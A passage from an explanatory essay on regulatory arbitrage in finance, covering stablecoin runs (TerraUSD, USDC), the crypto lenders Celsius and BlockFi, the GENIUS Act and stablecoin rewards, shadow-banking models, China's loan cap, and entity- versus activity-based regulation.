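5. The trading firm buys 10 million coins for $9.9 million, returns them to Circle for $10 million and makes $100,000. Its purchases push the price back up.

Most stablecoin holders can sell their coins but cannot redeem them with the issuer. Issuers deal mainly with businesses whose identity they have checked, and Tether has set a minimum redemption of $100,000. Ordinary holders therefore rely on trading firms to pay close to a dollar per coin. Yiming Ma, Yao Zeng and Anthony Lee Zhang found in *Stablecoin Runs and the Centralization of Arbitrage* (2023) that only about six firms redeemed Tether in an average month, compared with about 520 for USDC. They argue that having more such firms keeps the price steadier but makes runs more likely. When few firms can redeem, early sellers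 lower the price they receive, so they gain less by selling first.

Early demand for stablecoins came largely from traders who needed a dollar that could move between crypto exchanges at any time, and some exchanges had trouble getting bank accounts. Savers looking for interest contributed little. USDC and Tether grew very quickly in 2020 and 2021, when neither paid interest and Treasury bills paid almost nothing. Lighter rules help explain why the issuers were not banks, but explain less of the demand for the coins.

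### The collapse of TerraUSD

TerraUSD, a coin from Terraform Labs, had no dollar reserves that holders could claim. Instead, anyone could swap one TerraUSD for $1 worth of Luna, a sister token with a floating price. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for newly issued Luna, sell the Luna for $1 and keep two cents. The swap also destroyed the TerraUSD, which reduced TerraUSD's supply.

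This worked only while other people wanted to buy Luna. The lower its price, the more new Luna each swap created:

| Price of Luna | New Luna created to redeem 1 billion TerraUSD |
|---|---|
| $80 | 12.5 million |
| $1 | 1 billion |
| 1 cent | 100 billion |

At the start of May 2022, about 345 million Luna were in circulation, trading at around $80 each. Roughly three-quarters of the approximately $18 billion of TerraUSD was deposited in Anchor, a lending programme that paid depositors about 19.5% a year. Anchor earned less than this from its borrowers, and subsidies from Terraform's side covered the difference.

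The collapse took a week:

1. On 7 May large holders withdrew from Anchor and sold TerraUSD for other stablecoins. Terraform had just removed $150 million of TerraUSD from the main trading pool, so the pool could absorb less selling. The price slipped below 99 cents.
2. Other Anchor depositors began to leave. A foundation linked to Terraform spent most of a bitcoin reserve worth about $3 billion to support the price, but on 9 May TerraUSD fell below 70 cents.
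3. Traders swapped TerraUSD for Luna and sold the Luna at once. Its price fell, so the next swaps created even more of it.
4. By 13 May there were about 6.5 trillion Luna, each worth a tiny fraction of a cent. The operators of the blockchain, the shared ledger that recorded both tokens, had halted it twice.

TerraUSD and Luna lost roughly $40 billion of market value, more than holders had paid for them. Jiageng Liu, Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar traced the transactions in *Anatomy of a Run* (2023) and found no sign that a single attacker had caused the collapse. Wealthier and more sophisticated investors got out first, much as large institutions had in the money market fund run of 2008, while some small investors bought more as the price fell.

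TerraUSD had lost its peg a year earlier, in May 2021, and recovered because a trading firm secretly bought large amounts of the coin. Terraform credited its software with the recovery. Investors were therefore relying on support that they did not know about and that nobody had promised to provide again. A jury found Terraform and its co-founder Do Kwon liable for fraud in 2024, and Kwon pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2025.

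### Celsius took deposits without a bank charter

Celsius, an American company that told customers to "unbank yourself", advertised yields as high as 17% on crypto-assets. Customers could normally withdraw coins from its "Earn" accounts at any time. Celsius lent the coins to trading firms, placed them in automated lending programmes and financed bitcoin mining. It also locked up much of its customers' ether, a cryptocurrency, to earn fees for helping to run the Ethereum network, which did not yet allow locked-up ether to be withdrawn. Celsius thus funded long-term and hard-to-sell assets with coins its customers could withdraw on demand, but it had no deposit insurance and could not borrow from the Federal Reserve.

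After TerraUSD collapsed, customers withdrew faster than Celsius could raise coins. Celsius froze withdrawals on 12 June 2022 and filed for bankruptcy a month later, owing customers about $4.7 billion. In January 2023 the bankruptcy judge ruled that the coins in Earn accounts belonged to Celsius, because its terms of use had transferred ownership to the company. That made the account holders unsecured creditors, like uninsured depositors of a failed bank, but without the priority that American law gives depositors. Under a plan that took effect in January 2024, Celsius began returning more than $3 billion in crypto and cash to creditors.

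Shoba Pillay, the court-appointed examiner, reported in January 2023 that Celsius had set its rates to beat competitors rather than according to what it earned. From 2018 to June 2022 it owed customers $1.36 billion more in rewards than it made from investing their coins. It supported the price of its own token, CEL, by buying at least $558 million of it, while its founder, Alex Mashinsky, sold at least $68 million. The company told customers that it lent against collateral, but by mid-2021 about a third of its institutional lending was unsecured. In the last days before the freeze, it used some new customers' deposits to pay customers who were leaving.

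Much of this was fraud, to which Mashinsky pleaded guilty in 2024. The regulatory arbitrage was in the Earn account, which was in substance a deposit but which Celsius offered without a bank's capital or supervision. A bank supervisor would routinely have compared the rates Celsius paid with the income it earned, and might have found the gap years earlier.

### BlockFi and securities law

BlockFi, a competitor of Celsius, offered similar accounts from 2019. By December 2021 it held about $10.4 billion for more than 570,000 customers. Bank regulators had not required it to get a charter, but securities law applies to anyone who raises money from the public in certain ways.

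In February 2022 the SEC found that customers who opened BlockFi interest accounts had in effect bought notes. They handed over crypto-assets in return for variable interest, and BlockFi pooled the assets and chose how to invest them. The SEC therefore considered the accounts securities, which BlockFi had failed to register. It also found that BlockFi had operated as an unregistered investment company and had misstated its risks. BlockFi's website said that its institutional loans were typically over-collateralised, but only 16% of those it made in 2020 were.

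BlockFi agreed to pay $100 million, split between the SEC and 32 states, without admitting or denying the findings. It stopped opening the accounts for Americans and planned to register a replacement. Securities law thus covered an activity that bank law had not, but its main remedy was disclosure. Registration would have required BlockFi to tell customers more about its loans, but not to hold capital or cash against withdrawals. BlockFi went bankrupt that November after the collapse of the exchange FTX, to which it was heavily exposed.

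### USDC and Silicon Valley Bank

USDC had real reserves, but $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion was on deposit at Silicon Valley Bank when regulators closed it on Friday 10 March 2023. Deposit insurance covered only $250,000 of that. Circle, USDC's issuer, disclosed the exposure late that evening, and the next day USDC fell to about 87 cents.

Even if Circle had recovered nothing from the bank, it would have had $36.7 billion for 40 billion coins, or about 92 cents each. The price fell below that partly because Circle could not redeem coins while banks were shut for the weekend and the exchange Coinbase had stopped converting USDC into dollars at par, so holders who wanted to leave had to take whatever buyers offered. Holders also had reason to fear waiting until Monday, because if Circle had recovered nothing and redeemed half the coins at $1, the other half would have had only 83.5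 cents each behind them.

On Sunday the federal authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, and USDC soon returned to a dollar. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) recovered the cost of covering uninsured deposits through a levy on banks. Circle benefited from the banks' safety net without contributing to the levy. Despite the guarantee, holders redeemed roughly $10 billion of USDC over the following weeks.

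### The comparison with private banknotes

Before the Civil War, hundreds of American banks issued their own paper dollars. Gary Gorton and Jeffery Zhang compare stablecoins with these notes in *Taming Wildcat Stablecoins* (2021). They argue that money works well only if people accept it at face value with "no questions asked". Notes from distant or doubtful banks didn't meet this standard. Merchants looked up their value in printed guides and might accept a $10 note for only $9.80.

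Congress created national banks in 1863 and required them to back their notes with federal bonds. It later imposed a 10% tax on state bank notes, which drove them out of circulation. But state banks survived by taking deposits, which the tax did not cover and customers could spend by cheque. The runs of the following decades were largely on deposits. Gorton and Zhang suggest requiring stablecoin issuers to become insured banks or to back every coin with Treasuries or central bank reserves. They also consider a digital dollar from the Federal Reserve, combined with a tax on private coins.

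Other research is more favorable to the old banks. Arthur Rolnick and Warren Weber (1983) studied banks in four states with relatively open entry. About half eventually closed, but less than a third of those that closed failed to pay noteholders in full. Falling prices of the state bonds the banks held explain many of the failures better than fraud does. Some of the discount on notes also reflected the cost of taking them back to a distant bank to exchange for gold or silver, a cost that hardly exists for a digital coin.

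These objections weaken the idea that private money is usually a swindle, but they do not rebut Gorton and Zhang's main point, since holders of USDC began asking questions when less than a tenth of its reserve was in doubt. Rolnick and Weber's work also suggests that the type of backing matters a lot. A coin backed by bills due within three months would be much less exposed to falling bond prices than a note backed by long-term state debt.

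### The GENIUS Act

In July 2025, the U.S. Congress passed the *GENIUS Act*, whose rules are close to the second of those options. *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later compared the act to the 1863 law. From 18 January 2027, only a permitted issuer may issue a payment stablecoin in the United States. Anyone who knowingly breaks this rule faces up to five years in prison.

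Permitted issuers are subsidiaries of insured banks or credit unions, and firms that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) or a state has approved. The state option is for issuers with no more than $10 billion of coins outstanding (House Financial Services Committee, 2025). Public companies outside finance need unanimous approval from a committee of the Treasury secretary and officials of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC.

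An issuer must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of coins. The reserves may consist of cash, balances at the Federal Reserve, bank deposits, Treasuries that mature within 93 days, certain overnight repos, and money market funds that hold only these assets. The issuer generally cannot pledge or reuse the reserves, and it must publish their composition every month. An issuer that backed its coins with long-dated bonds or a sister token could not qualify.

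The law still lets issuers hold reserves in bank deposits far above the insurance limit, the weakness that hurt USDC in 2023, although regulators can restrict such deposits. The coins themselves have no deposit insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* notes that bank capital standards do not apply to issuers. Regulators set lighter standards for them, which matter because an issuer with exactly $1 behind each coin has nothing to absorb a loss. If an issuer fails, coin holders have first claim on the reserves.

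Issuers must also publish a policy for timely redemption. In October 2026 the OCC finalised a rule requiring the issuers it supervises to pay within two business days. An issuer must also tell the OCC within 24 hours if redemption requests exceed 10% of a coin's outstanding value, according to *The OCC Left One Door Open on Stablecoin Yield* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter. The OCC dropped a proposed 20-day cap on the average maturity of reserves.

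These rules let exchanges keep selling coins from issuers without a permit until July 2028, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. American exchanges may not sell a foreign issuer's coins unless the issuer can carry out legal orders to freeze or block them.

### Rewards from exchanges

The act bars issuers from paying holders "any form of interest or yield" solely for holding, using or keeping a coin. Banks wanted this ban to protect their deposits. Unlike the deposit-rate ceilings of 1933, which sent savers elsewhere by limiting what banks could pay, the ban restricts banks' competitors.

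Exchanges can offer something very similar to interest. Gayed reports that Circle earned $667.7 million in one quarter on an average of $76.5 billion of USDC, or about 3.5% a year. Under a contract between the two companies, Coinbase receives all the reserve income on USDC held on its own platform and half of what remains. Suppose a customer keeps $10,000 of USDC there for a year:

1. Circle earns about $350 on the reserves behind the coins.
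2. Circle pays the $350 to Coinbase.
3. Coinbase pays the customer a reward, which at its top rate of 3.5% is also $350.

If Circle paid the customer directly, it would break the law. An average savings account pays 0.38%, or $38 on the same balance, according to ABC News' *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards* (2026). Banks are free to pay more, and money market funds already do. But a bank has to pay for insurance and capital, which an exchange does not.

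It is less clear whether Congress meant to allow such rewards. The crypto firms point out that the ban names only issuers, and the Congressional Research Service found no restriction on exchanges paying their customers. Senator John Hickenlooper submitted an amendment, reproduced on GovInfo, that would have extended the ban to issuers' affiliates and to indirect payments, but Congress did not include it in the final law. The omission is some evidence for the crypto firms' reading, but senators submit many amendments that never get a vote. A reward that an exchange funds from reserve income and pays just for holding the coin is economically hard to distinguish from interest, which makes it a good example of regulatory arbitrage.

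Banks say that these rewards will draw away deposits they would have lent. Community banks estimate that allowing rewards would reduce lending by $850 billion or more, while White House economists estimated that a ban on yield would increase lending by only $2.1 billion, or 0.02%. The banks' figure is about 11 times all the USDC in circulation, so it depends on stablecoins growing enormously. Money market funds showed in the late 1970s and early 1980s that such growth is possible. But when an issuer buys a Treasury bill, the seller usually puts the money in a bank, so most deposits would probably move between banks rather than disappear. Small banks that rely on local savers would have more to lose than the system as a whole.

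Consumer groups have sided with the banks because customers may assume that an account paying 3.5% has deposit insurance. Crypto firms reply that customers should be able to share in the income their dollars earn.

In February 2026 the OCC proposed a compromise. If an issuer paid an exchange and the exchange paid customers for holding the coin, the OCC would presume that the issuer was breaking the ban unless the issuer proved otherwise. The Blockchain Association, a trade group, objected that this reversed the burden of proof and went beyond the law. In the final rule the OCC removed the presumption and said it would judge arrangements case by case.

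Reports of the rule's effect differ. ABC News reported that exchanges could keep passing earnings to customers, but Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) reported that they still could not pay customers simply for holding coins. Gayed read the rule as neither approving such rewards nor presuming them illegal, which best fits the OCC's decision to leave interest undefined. The American Bankers Association complained that the rule would "preserve the status quo for crypto platforms". Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, warned that it creates uncertainty that the Supreme Court may eventually have to settle.

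Congress could settle it sooner through the Clarity Act, a broader crypto bill that the House has passed. According to Roll Call, the Senate version would allow rewards for real activity, such as supplying coins to a trading pool, but not payments equivalent to deposit interest. Regulators would have to define the difference within a year. If banks with less than $10 billion of assets suffered serious losses of deposits, regulators could also ban rewards they had allowed.

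The bill got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate on 15 September, EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports. Rewards were one obstacle. Another was that many Democrats had made their support conditional on ethics rules covering President Trump's crypto businesses, according to Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November, and new committee leaders may look harder at rewards, according to PYMNTS's *What the 2026 Midterms Mean for Crypto, Banks and Stablecoin Regulation* (2026). If the Senate does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

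The European Union's first law on stablecoins, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation of 2023, bars both issuers and exchanges from paying interest on them. The ban covers any reward or other benefit tied to how long a customer holds a coin. The stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024. Only banks and licensed electronic-money firms may issue coins tied to a single currency, and every holder has the right to redeem at face value. Tether did not seek approval, and large exchanges stopped offering its coin to European customers. But the regulation also requires issuers to keep at least 30% of their reserves in bank deposits, which leaves European coins more exposed to a bank failure than USDC was in 2023.

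## When a stricter rule still helps although activity moves outside it

Tougher bank rules pushed some home and company loans to nonbank lenders. Such rules can still reduce total losses, depending on how much lending moves and how much riskier it is outside the banks.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose banks make 100 loans and lose an average of $3 on each, or $300 in total. A new rule cuts their average loss to $1 a loan, but nonbank lenders lose $4 on the same kind of loan. If 40 loans move to nonbank lenders, banks lose $60 and nonbank lenders lose $160. The total loss falls from $300 to $220, so the rule still helps.

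Now suppose that the outside lenders depend on a backstop, such as credit lines from the banks. When they fail, they damage the banks too, and the loss on each outside loan comes to $9:

| Loans that move | Total loss if outside loans lose $4 | Total loss if outside loans lose $9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 25 | $175 | $300 |
| 40 | $220 | $420 |
| 67 | $301 | $636 |

The break-even share of loans moving outside the banks is the reduction in the loss on each bank loan, divided by the gap between the outside loss and the new bank loss. If the rule cuts the loss on each bank loan from $3 to $1 and the outside loss is $4, the break-even share is 2 ÷ 3, so the rule reduces total losses if fewer than two thirds of the loans move. If the outside loss is $9, the share is 2 ÷ 8, and the rule reduces total losses only if fewer than a quarter move.

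Tightening the rule further has a smaller benefit. If 60 loans remain at the banks and a stricter rule cuts the loss on each from $1 to 80 cents, it saves at most $12. If each loan that moves outside the banks loses $4, total losses rise once four of the 60 move.

### A bank that can undo the rule

The calculation takes the share that moves and the outside loss as given. Economists have built models that derive both from the incentives of banks and their creditors.

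In *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation*, Plantin (2014) concludes that a looser capital requirement can be best. In his model, people use their claims on a bank to pay for goods. If the bank loses money, its customers have less to spend, and the firms that sell to them must change their production plans at a cost. The bank ignores this cost and borrows too much, so a capital requirement helps.

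Plantin then lets the bank sell claims on its loans to a money market fund without the regulator's knowledge. The fund cannot tell whether the bank needs cash for a good investment or knows that its loans are bad, so it pays a low price.

Suppose the loans have a 90% chance of being good and the bank has a 50% chance of having a profitable use for cash. Under supervision, the bank commits to selling the same share of its loans whatever it learns about them, so investors pay 90 cents for each dollar that the bank promises to pay if the loans are good. In the secret market, a bank with good loans and no profitable use for cash does not sell, which lowers the price to about 82 cents. If a stricter rule stops the bank from promising $10 under supervision, it raises $9 less there. To raise that $9 in secret, it has to promise $11, so the rule increases the risk that its creditors bear.

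This happens over a middle range of capital requirements. A regulator can avoid it by loosening the requirement until trading in the secret market stops. Or it can make the requirement so strict that a bank using the secret market already sells everything there, while a bank that stays away is very safe. The strict rule works better if banks are unlikely to use the secret market.

A stricter rule can also leave riskier loans backing deposits. Plantin explains that banks prefer to sell their safest loans in the secret market because buyers there worry less about what the bank might be hiding.

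The case for looser rules weakens if secret sales become much more expensive as the bank sells more, because the bank may then replace only part of the borrowing it has lost. Plantin also finds that shadow banking can be useful if the capital requirement is too strict. He suggests this may help explain why American regulators made their exemption for conduits permanent in 2004, although the regulators gave a different reason.

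### Shadow banks as competitors

In *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System*, Begenau and Landvoigt (2021) find that a higher capital requirement makes the whole system safer even though shadow banks borrow more. In their model, commercial banks and shadow banks hold the same assets and compete for the same households' money. Households value both kinds of deposit but treat them as imperfect substitutes. The government insures commercial bank deposits. Shadow banks face occasional runs, and if one defaults, there is an 85% chance that the government rescues its creditors.

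A higher capital requirement reduces the advantage that commercial banks get from deposit insurance, so shadow banks face less competition and have less reason to borrow heavily. But it also makes insured deposits scarcer, so households accept lower interest from shadow banks, which encourages those banks to borrow more. When Begenau and Landvoigt fitted the model to American data from 1999 to 2019, the second effect was slightly stronger.

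They compared several requirements with a starting point of 10%:

| Capital requirement | Commercial bank defaults | Shadow bank defaults | Value of deposits as money | Household welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | −65% | +3% | −2.2% | +0.046% |
| 16% | −89% | +7% | −4.2% | +0.054% |
| 20% | −98% | +14% | −7.0% | +0.044% |
| 30% | −100% | +34% | −14.1% | +0.005% |

In the model, the best requirement is 16%. At that level, shadow banks' share of debt rises from 32.0% to 33.4%, though their share of assets falls slightly. The asset-weighted average default rate across both kinds of bank roughly halves, from 0.25% to 0.12% a quarter, so the migration is far too small to cancel the benefit. But the welfare gain is tiny and varies little for requirements between 13% and 20%, so the model is only a rough guide to the right number.

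Begenau and Landvoigt also ran versions without the scarcity effect. The best requirement was then 15% with or without shadow banks, but the gain was 0.047% with them and 0.071% without them. Much of the difference arises because the rule covers less of the system when shadow banks exist.

The loss outside the banks is one of the model's less certain parts. The shadow bank default rate comes from Moody's figures for only 2018 and 2019, two calm years. The economists chose the 85% chance of a rescue so that shadow banks in the model would borrow about as much as real ones, rather than measuring it directly.

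### Reputation as a substitute for rules

Regulators know less than banks about which investments are sound, so a rule that blocks bad investments also blocks some good ones. Ordonez (2018), in *Sustainable Shadow Banking*, argues that shadow banking can improve welfare because escaping the rule is worth more to a bank with a good investment than to one with a bad investment.

Suppose avoiding regulation is worth $5 to a bank with a good investment and $2 to a bank with a bad one. A $3 tax on shadow activity would keep the second bank under regulation and let the first one leave. Ordonez proposes combining such a tax with a subsidy for regulated activity, so that banks sort themselves this way.

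Unregulated banks still need a reason not to gamble, and according to Plantin, a 2013 version of Ordonez's paper relied on their concern for their reputations. Suppose a gamble earns a bank $5 today but has a 30% chance of destroying future business worth $20. The expected cost is $6, so the bank refrains. If a recession cuts the value of that business to $10, the expected cost falls to $3 and the gamble becomes attractive.

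Concern for their reputations helped persuade the sponsors of money market funds to cover losses in 2007, but such concern did not stop the crypto lender Celsius from misleading its customers.

### Why the models disagree

The main disagreement is over how easily a regulated bank can get round the rule. In Plantin's model, a bank can replace each dollar of forbidden borrowing with more than a dollar of hidden promises. In Begenau and Landvoigt's, commercial banks have to comply, and shadow banks can grow only as far as households will accept shadow-bank deposits in place of insured ones. Ordonez's more favourable view of shadow banking depends on the rule being too strict and on reputation restraining the banks that leave the regulated sector.

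The conduits of 2004 to 2007 resemble Plantin's secret market, because banks used them to fund and guarantee loans with little capital. Corporate loans that banks sold to unaffiliated investors fit Begenau and Landvoigt's model better, but that model has no credit lines from commercial banks to shadow banks. Adding credit lines would probably increase the loss from outside activity, as in the $9 example.

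*The Unintended Consequences of Banking Regulations* (Xie, 2022) describes a model by Martinez-Miera and Repullo in which a higher capital requirement makes the loans that stay at banks safer and those that move elsewhere riskier, so overall risk could rise or fall. A capital requirement still improves welfare in the model, but only up to a certain level.

### How far American regulation reaches

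A rule directly protects only the part of the financial system it covers. Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022) used Federal Reserve data to measure the regulated share from 1980 to 2020 in *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*. They counted an institution as regulated if a public agency oversaw its financial soundness. Unregulated institutions held about 35% of financial assets until the late 1990s and about 25% by 2020.

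Bank regulation nevertheless covers a smaller share of assets than it once did. Deposit-taking institutions' share of regulated assets fell from about two thirds in the early 1980s to about one third in 2020. Regulated assets here include those of mutual funds, which face no bank-style capital requirement. Pension funds count as unregulated, although they face little risk of a run.

The Federal Reserve's annual stress tests cover companies that hold only about 20% of regulated assets. During credit booms, regulators can also raise the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra capital requirement. Together, the two tools cover about 35% of regulated assets, or roughly a quarter of all assets in the data.

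The data leave out hedge funds and private equity firms, which by one estimate held assets worth about 12% of GDP, or roughly $2.4 trillion. Including them would raise the unregulated share in 2020 by less than two percentage points, so the omission does not explain the share's long decline.

Arseneau and colleagues found that regulated institutions grew relative to unregulated ones during the credit boom of the 1980s, while the reverse happened before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that the later shift could have served as a warning. Two booms provide little evidence, however, and the researchers make no claim about causes. Their data show who held an asset, but not whether a rule caused it to move there. For instance, they count a conduit's loans as outside the regulatory perimeter even when a bank has guaranteed the conduit's debt.

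### China's loan cap and wealth-management products

From the mid-1990s, Chinese regulators told banks to lend no more than 75% of their deposits, so that the banks would have cash for withdrawals. Regulators enforced the cap loosely until 2008, then began checking each bank's year-end figures more carefully. By mid-2011 they were checking average daily balances.

The cap barely affected the four largest state-owned banks, which lent only about 57% of their deposits in 2008. It did constrain 12 smaller national banks. Hachem and Song (2017), in *A New Perspective on China’s Credit Boom*, describe how these banks responded:

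1. A small bank sold savers a short-term "wealth-management product" that paid more than a deposit.
2. It did not explicitly guarantee the savers' money, so the product stayed off its balance sheet.
3. It invested the money away from the regulators' reach, usually through a trust company, which the loan cap did not cover.
4. Savers generally assumed that the bank would repay them anyway.

These off-balance-sheet products grew from almost nothing in 2007 to about 16% of GDP in 2014. Small banks had issued roughly 64% of the amount outstanding at the end of 2013.

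The rule was meant to make banks keep more cash, but Hachem and Song find that it increased total lending. If a saver moves ¥100 from a big bank that lends 57% of its deposits to a product that lends out everything, credit rises by ¥43. In their model, such shifts help outweigh the cut in small banks' ordinary lending.

The big banks also began to lend more of their deposits to companies and households, and less to other banks. This made emergency cash more expensive for the small banks that were competing with them for savers. In mid-2013 an interbank rate reached 11.6%. State policy banks supplied cheap cash, but the big banks borrowed much of it and lent it out at a rate almost 2.7 percentage points higher.

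Hachem and Song ran their model with stricter enforcement of the cap but without the large government stimulus of late 2008. The model produced a third of China's credit boom and half of the rise in interbank rates. They estimate that the stimulus had a similar-sized effect on credit.

The evidence that the cap encouraged off-balance-sheet products is stronger than the evidence for the estimate of one third. The banks that the cap constrained issued most of the products, as one would expect if they were avoiding the rule. But smaller banks may also have had more trouble attracting deposits, and VoxChina's *Fiscal Stimulus, Deposit Competition, and the Rise of Shadow Banking* offers an explanation based on the stimulus and competition for deposits. Hachem and Song (2016) note in *Liquidity Regulation and Unintended Financial Transformation in China* that regulators also raised the share of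 deposits banks had to hold as reserves, from 11% in 2007 to 21.5% in 2011.

Hachem and Song tested the stimulus explanation by comparing the returns that big and small banks paid on their products. In their model, if demand for loans had risen, big banks would have raised their returns by more than small banks when interbank rates rose. Small banks raised theirs by more, which fits a rule that mainly constrained small banks. The test supports their account only if the model describes competition between the banks correctly. *Liquidity Rules and Credit Booms* (Hachem and Song 2021), the published version, shows that the credit boom also depends on the big banks' power over interbank rates. The same rule might not cause a boom where many banks compete to lend to each other.

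Savers had some reason to expect a rescue. In *The difference between U.S. and China's credit booms*, Cendrowski (2014) reports that a product called Credit Equals Gold No. 1 needed a state bailout in January 2014 after failing to repay wealthy investors. China removed the 75% cap from its banking law in 2015, and in 2018 regulators barred financial firms from guaranteeing returns on such products.

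### The loss that data rarely show

The studies of mortgages and company loans estimate how much lending moved because of a rule. To apply the break-even calculation, researchers would also need to know how much more the loans that moved lost than they would have at a bank. That is hard to measure because the largest losses come in rare crises, and governments often step in before creditors bear them.

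Suppose outside lending loses $1 a loan in 39 years out of 40 and $121 in the remaining year. The average loss is $4 a loan, as in the first example. But if crises strike at random, a researcher with 20 years of data has about a 60% chance of seeing only $1 losses, and in that case would conclude that lending outside the banks was no more dangerous than lending inside them.

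## Regulating the firm or regulating the activity

How much lending moves to shadow banks depends partly on whether a rule covers a type of firm or a type of business. An entity-based rule applies to a firm because of characteristics such as its charter, size or designation. Some proposals for regulating AI also take this approach to large developers. An activity-based rule applies to anyone who engages in a given activity.

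Suppose a company that earns $10 million a year wants to borrow $70 million from either a bank or a private credit fund. An entity-based rule requires banks to fund 8% of their risk-weighted assets with equity. The bank needs $5.6 million of equity to make the loan, but the rule doesn't apply to the fund. An activity-based rule forbids anyone from lending a company more than six times its earnings. Neither lender can offer more than $60 million under this rule, so the company gains nothing by switching.

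The activity-based rule has a gap too. The company could raise the other $10 million by selling its offices to an investor and renting them back, which is much like borrowing but is not legally a loan. A diagram from the IMF (2014) shows both gaps on a grid of firms and activities. Business escapes a firm-based rule when it moves to another kind of firm, and an activity-based rule when firms switch to a different activity.

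The 2013 leveraged lending guidance combined the two approaches. It discouraged a particular kind of loan, but only at banks, and non-banks took over some of the lending.

Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, classify rules by what they constrain rather than whom they cover. They call a rule activity-based if regulators set it by looking at one activity alone, and entity-based if it limits a combination of activities within a firm. A cap on mortgages relative to house values is therefore activity-based even if it covers only banks, though they warn that such narrow coverage invites regulatory arbitrage. Liquidity minimums for investment funds are entity-based because they depend on a fund's whole balance sheet. The Financial Stability Board nevertheless describes its policies for asset managers as activity-based.

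### When each kind of rule works

Borio and his co-authors favour activity-based rules for a service when its breakdown would itself cause instability and regulators can make the service safe without considering the rest of the firm. For example, a rule on how quickly a payment system must recover from a computer failure makes sense whatever else the system's owner does.

Entity-based rules work better where the danger comes from a combination of activities. Suppose a firm with $20 million of cash runs two businesses, and a separate rule for each requires enough cash to survive a bad week:

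| Business | Cash needed in a bad week | Cash the firm has | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | $15 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Securities lending | $15 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Both in the same week | $30 million | $20 million | No |

When regulators test two activities separately, a firm can count the same cash toward both tests. AIG had a similar problem in September 2008, when its credit default swaps and its securities lending both drained cash. Regulators could make a firm set aside separate cash for each business, but this would be wasteful if the two rarely needed it at the same time. With an entity-based rule, regulators can instead consider the firm's total cash needs.

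Heavy borrowing and funding long-term assets with short-term debt are features of a firm's whole balance sheet. Borio and colleagues therefore put entity-based rules at the centre of financial regulation, with activity-based rules reinforcing them. For instance, a cap on mortgages relative to house values reduces the loss on each bad loan, and a capital requirement helps the bank absorb the remaining losses.

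Rules for firms and rules for activities can both make a crisis worse if regulators design them around one firm or trade at a time. Minimum liquidity requirements can lead funds to hoard cash and sell other assets, as prime money market funds did in March 2020. Margin requirements, which set how much collateral traders must post, rise when prices become volatile and can force traders to sell. Borio and his co-authors prefer rules that tighten in good times, when risks build up.

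### Same activity, same risk, same regulation

People who want tighter rules for new competitors to banks often use the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". It fits the Earn accounts at the crypto lender Celsius, which were effectively deposits, and stablecoin rewards that work like interest.

The slogan fails for many ordinary loans. Suppose a bank and a private credit fund each hold $100 of identical company loans, and the fund's investors cannot withdraw early:

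| | Bank | Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' money | $8 | $70 |
| Borrowed money | $92, mostly repayable on demand | $30, repayable over years |
| Owners' money after a 10% loss on the loans | −$2 | $60 |

The bank and the fund carry out the same activity, but the loss bankrupts only the bank. An 8% capital requirement would not affect the fund, which already has far more equity than that. Bank liquidity rules would make the fund hold cash for withdrawals its investors have no right to make. A fund with the same loans that offered quarterly withdrawals would need some of that cash.

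Size can also make the same activity more dangerous. If a company that handles 2% of a country's payments fails, most shops barely notice, but if one that handles 60% fails, many cannot sell anything. Borio and his co-authors conclude that regulators should set stricter standards for the larger company, even though this puts it at a disadvantage. A technology company that dominates payments may also need entity-based rules, because trouble in its other businesses could bring the payment service down. They suggest that such companies put their financial businesses into a separate subsidiary.

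*Fintech regulation* (2021), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise finds little scope to further harmonise the rules for banks and technology firms without harming more important goals. It argues for more entity-based rules for big technology companies, including rules on competition and keeping services running.

### The congruence principle

In *Congruent Financial Regulation*, Metrick and Tarullo (2021) propose a more flexible version of the same idea. Under their congruence principle, regulators would use economically similar tools wherever similar risks arise. Metrick and Tarullo consider a law to harmonise the rules desirable but unlikely, so they look for ways regulators could coordinate without one.

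The tools they suggest include capital requirements and minimum haircuts on repos. With illustrative numbers, this is what three investors would need to hold $100 million of the same mortgage securities:

| Investor | Rule | Own money needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 8% capital requirement, 100% risk weight | $8 million |
| Fund that borrows through repo | None; the lender asks for a 2% haircut | $2 million |
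| Fund that borrows through repo | 8% minimum haircut | $8 million |

The minimum haircut removes the fund's $6 million advantage. Without the minimum, the securities tend to end up with the fund. Acharya (2021), commenting on the paper, quotes the economist Larry White's "waterfall theorem", which says that risk moves through the financial system until it reaches the balance sheet with the lowest capital requirement.

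Metrick and Tarullo apply the principle to risky mortgages, which caused trouble in both 2008 and 2020, and to the Treasury market in March 2020. They argue that in both cases risk had built up outside the banks partly because of regulatory arbitrage. The Treasury case is less clear, because foreign investors and bond funds also sold heavily that month.

Setting the haircut equal to the capital requirement would not make the bank and the fund equally safe. The bank can fund its securities with insured deposits, which tend to stay in a crisis, while the fund's lender can refuse to renew an overnight repo. The fund could also borrow the $8 million haircut from someone else, because the rule limits only one loan, not the fund's total debt. This objection weakens the slogan more than it weakens the congruence principle, which calls for using similar tools in combination rather than the same number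 everywhere. But regulators would still have to decide how large a haircut is equivalent to a given capital requirement, which depends on how each investor funds itself.

### The power to designate a firm

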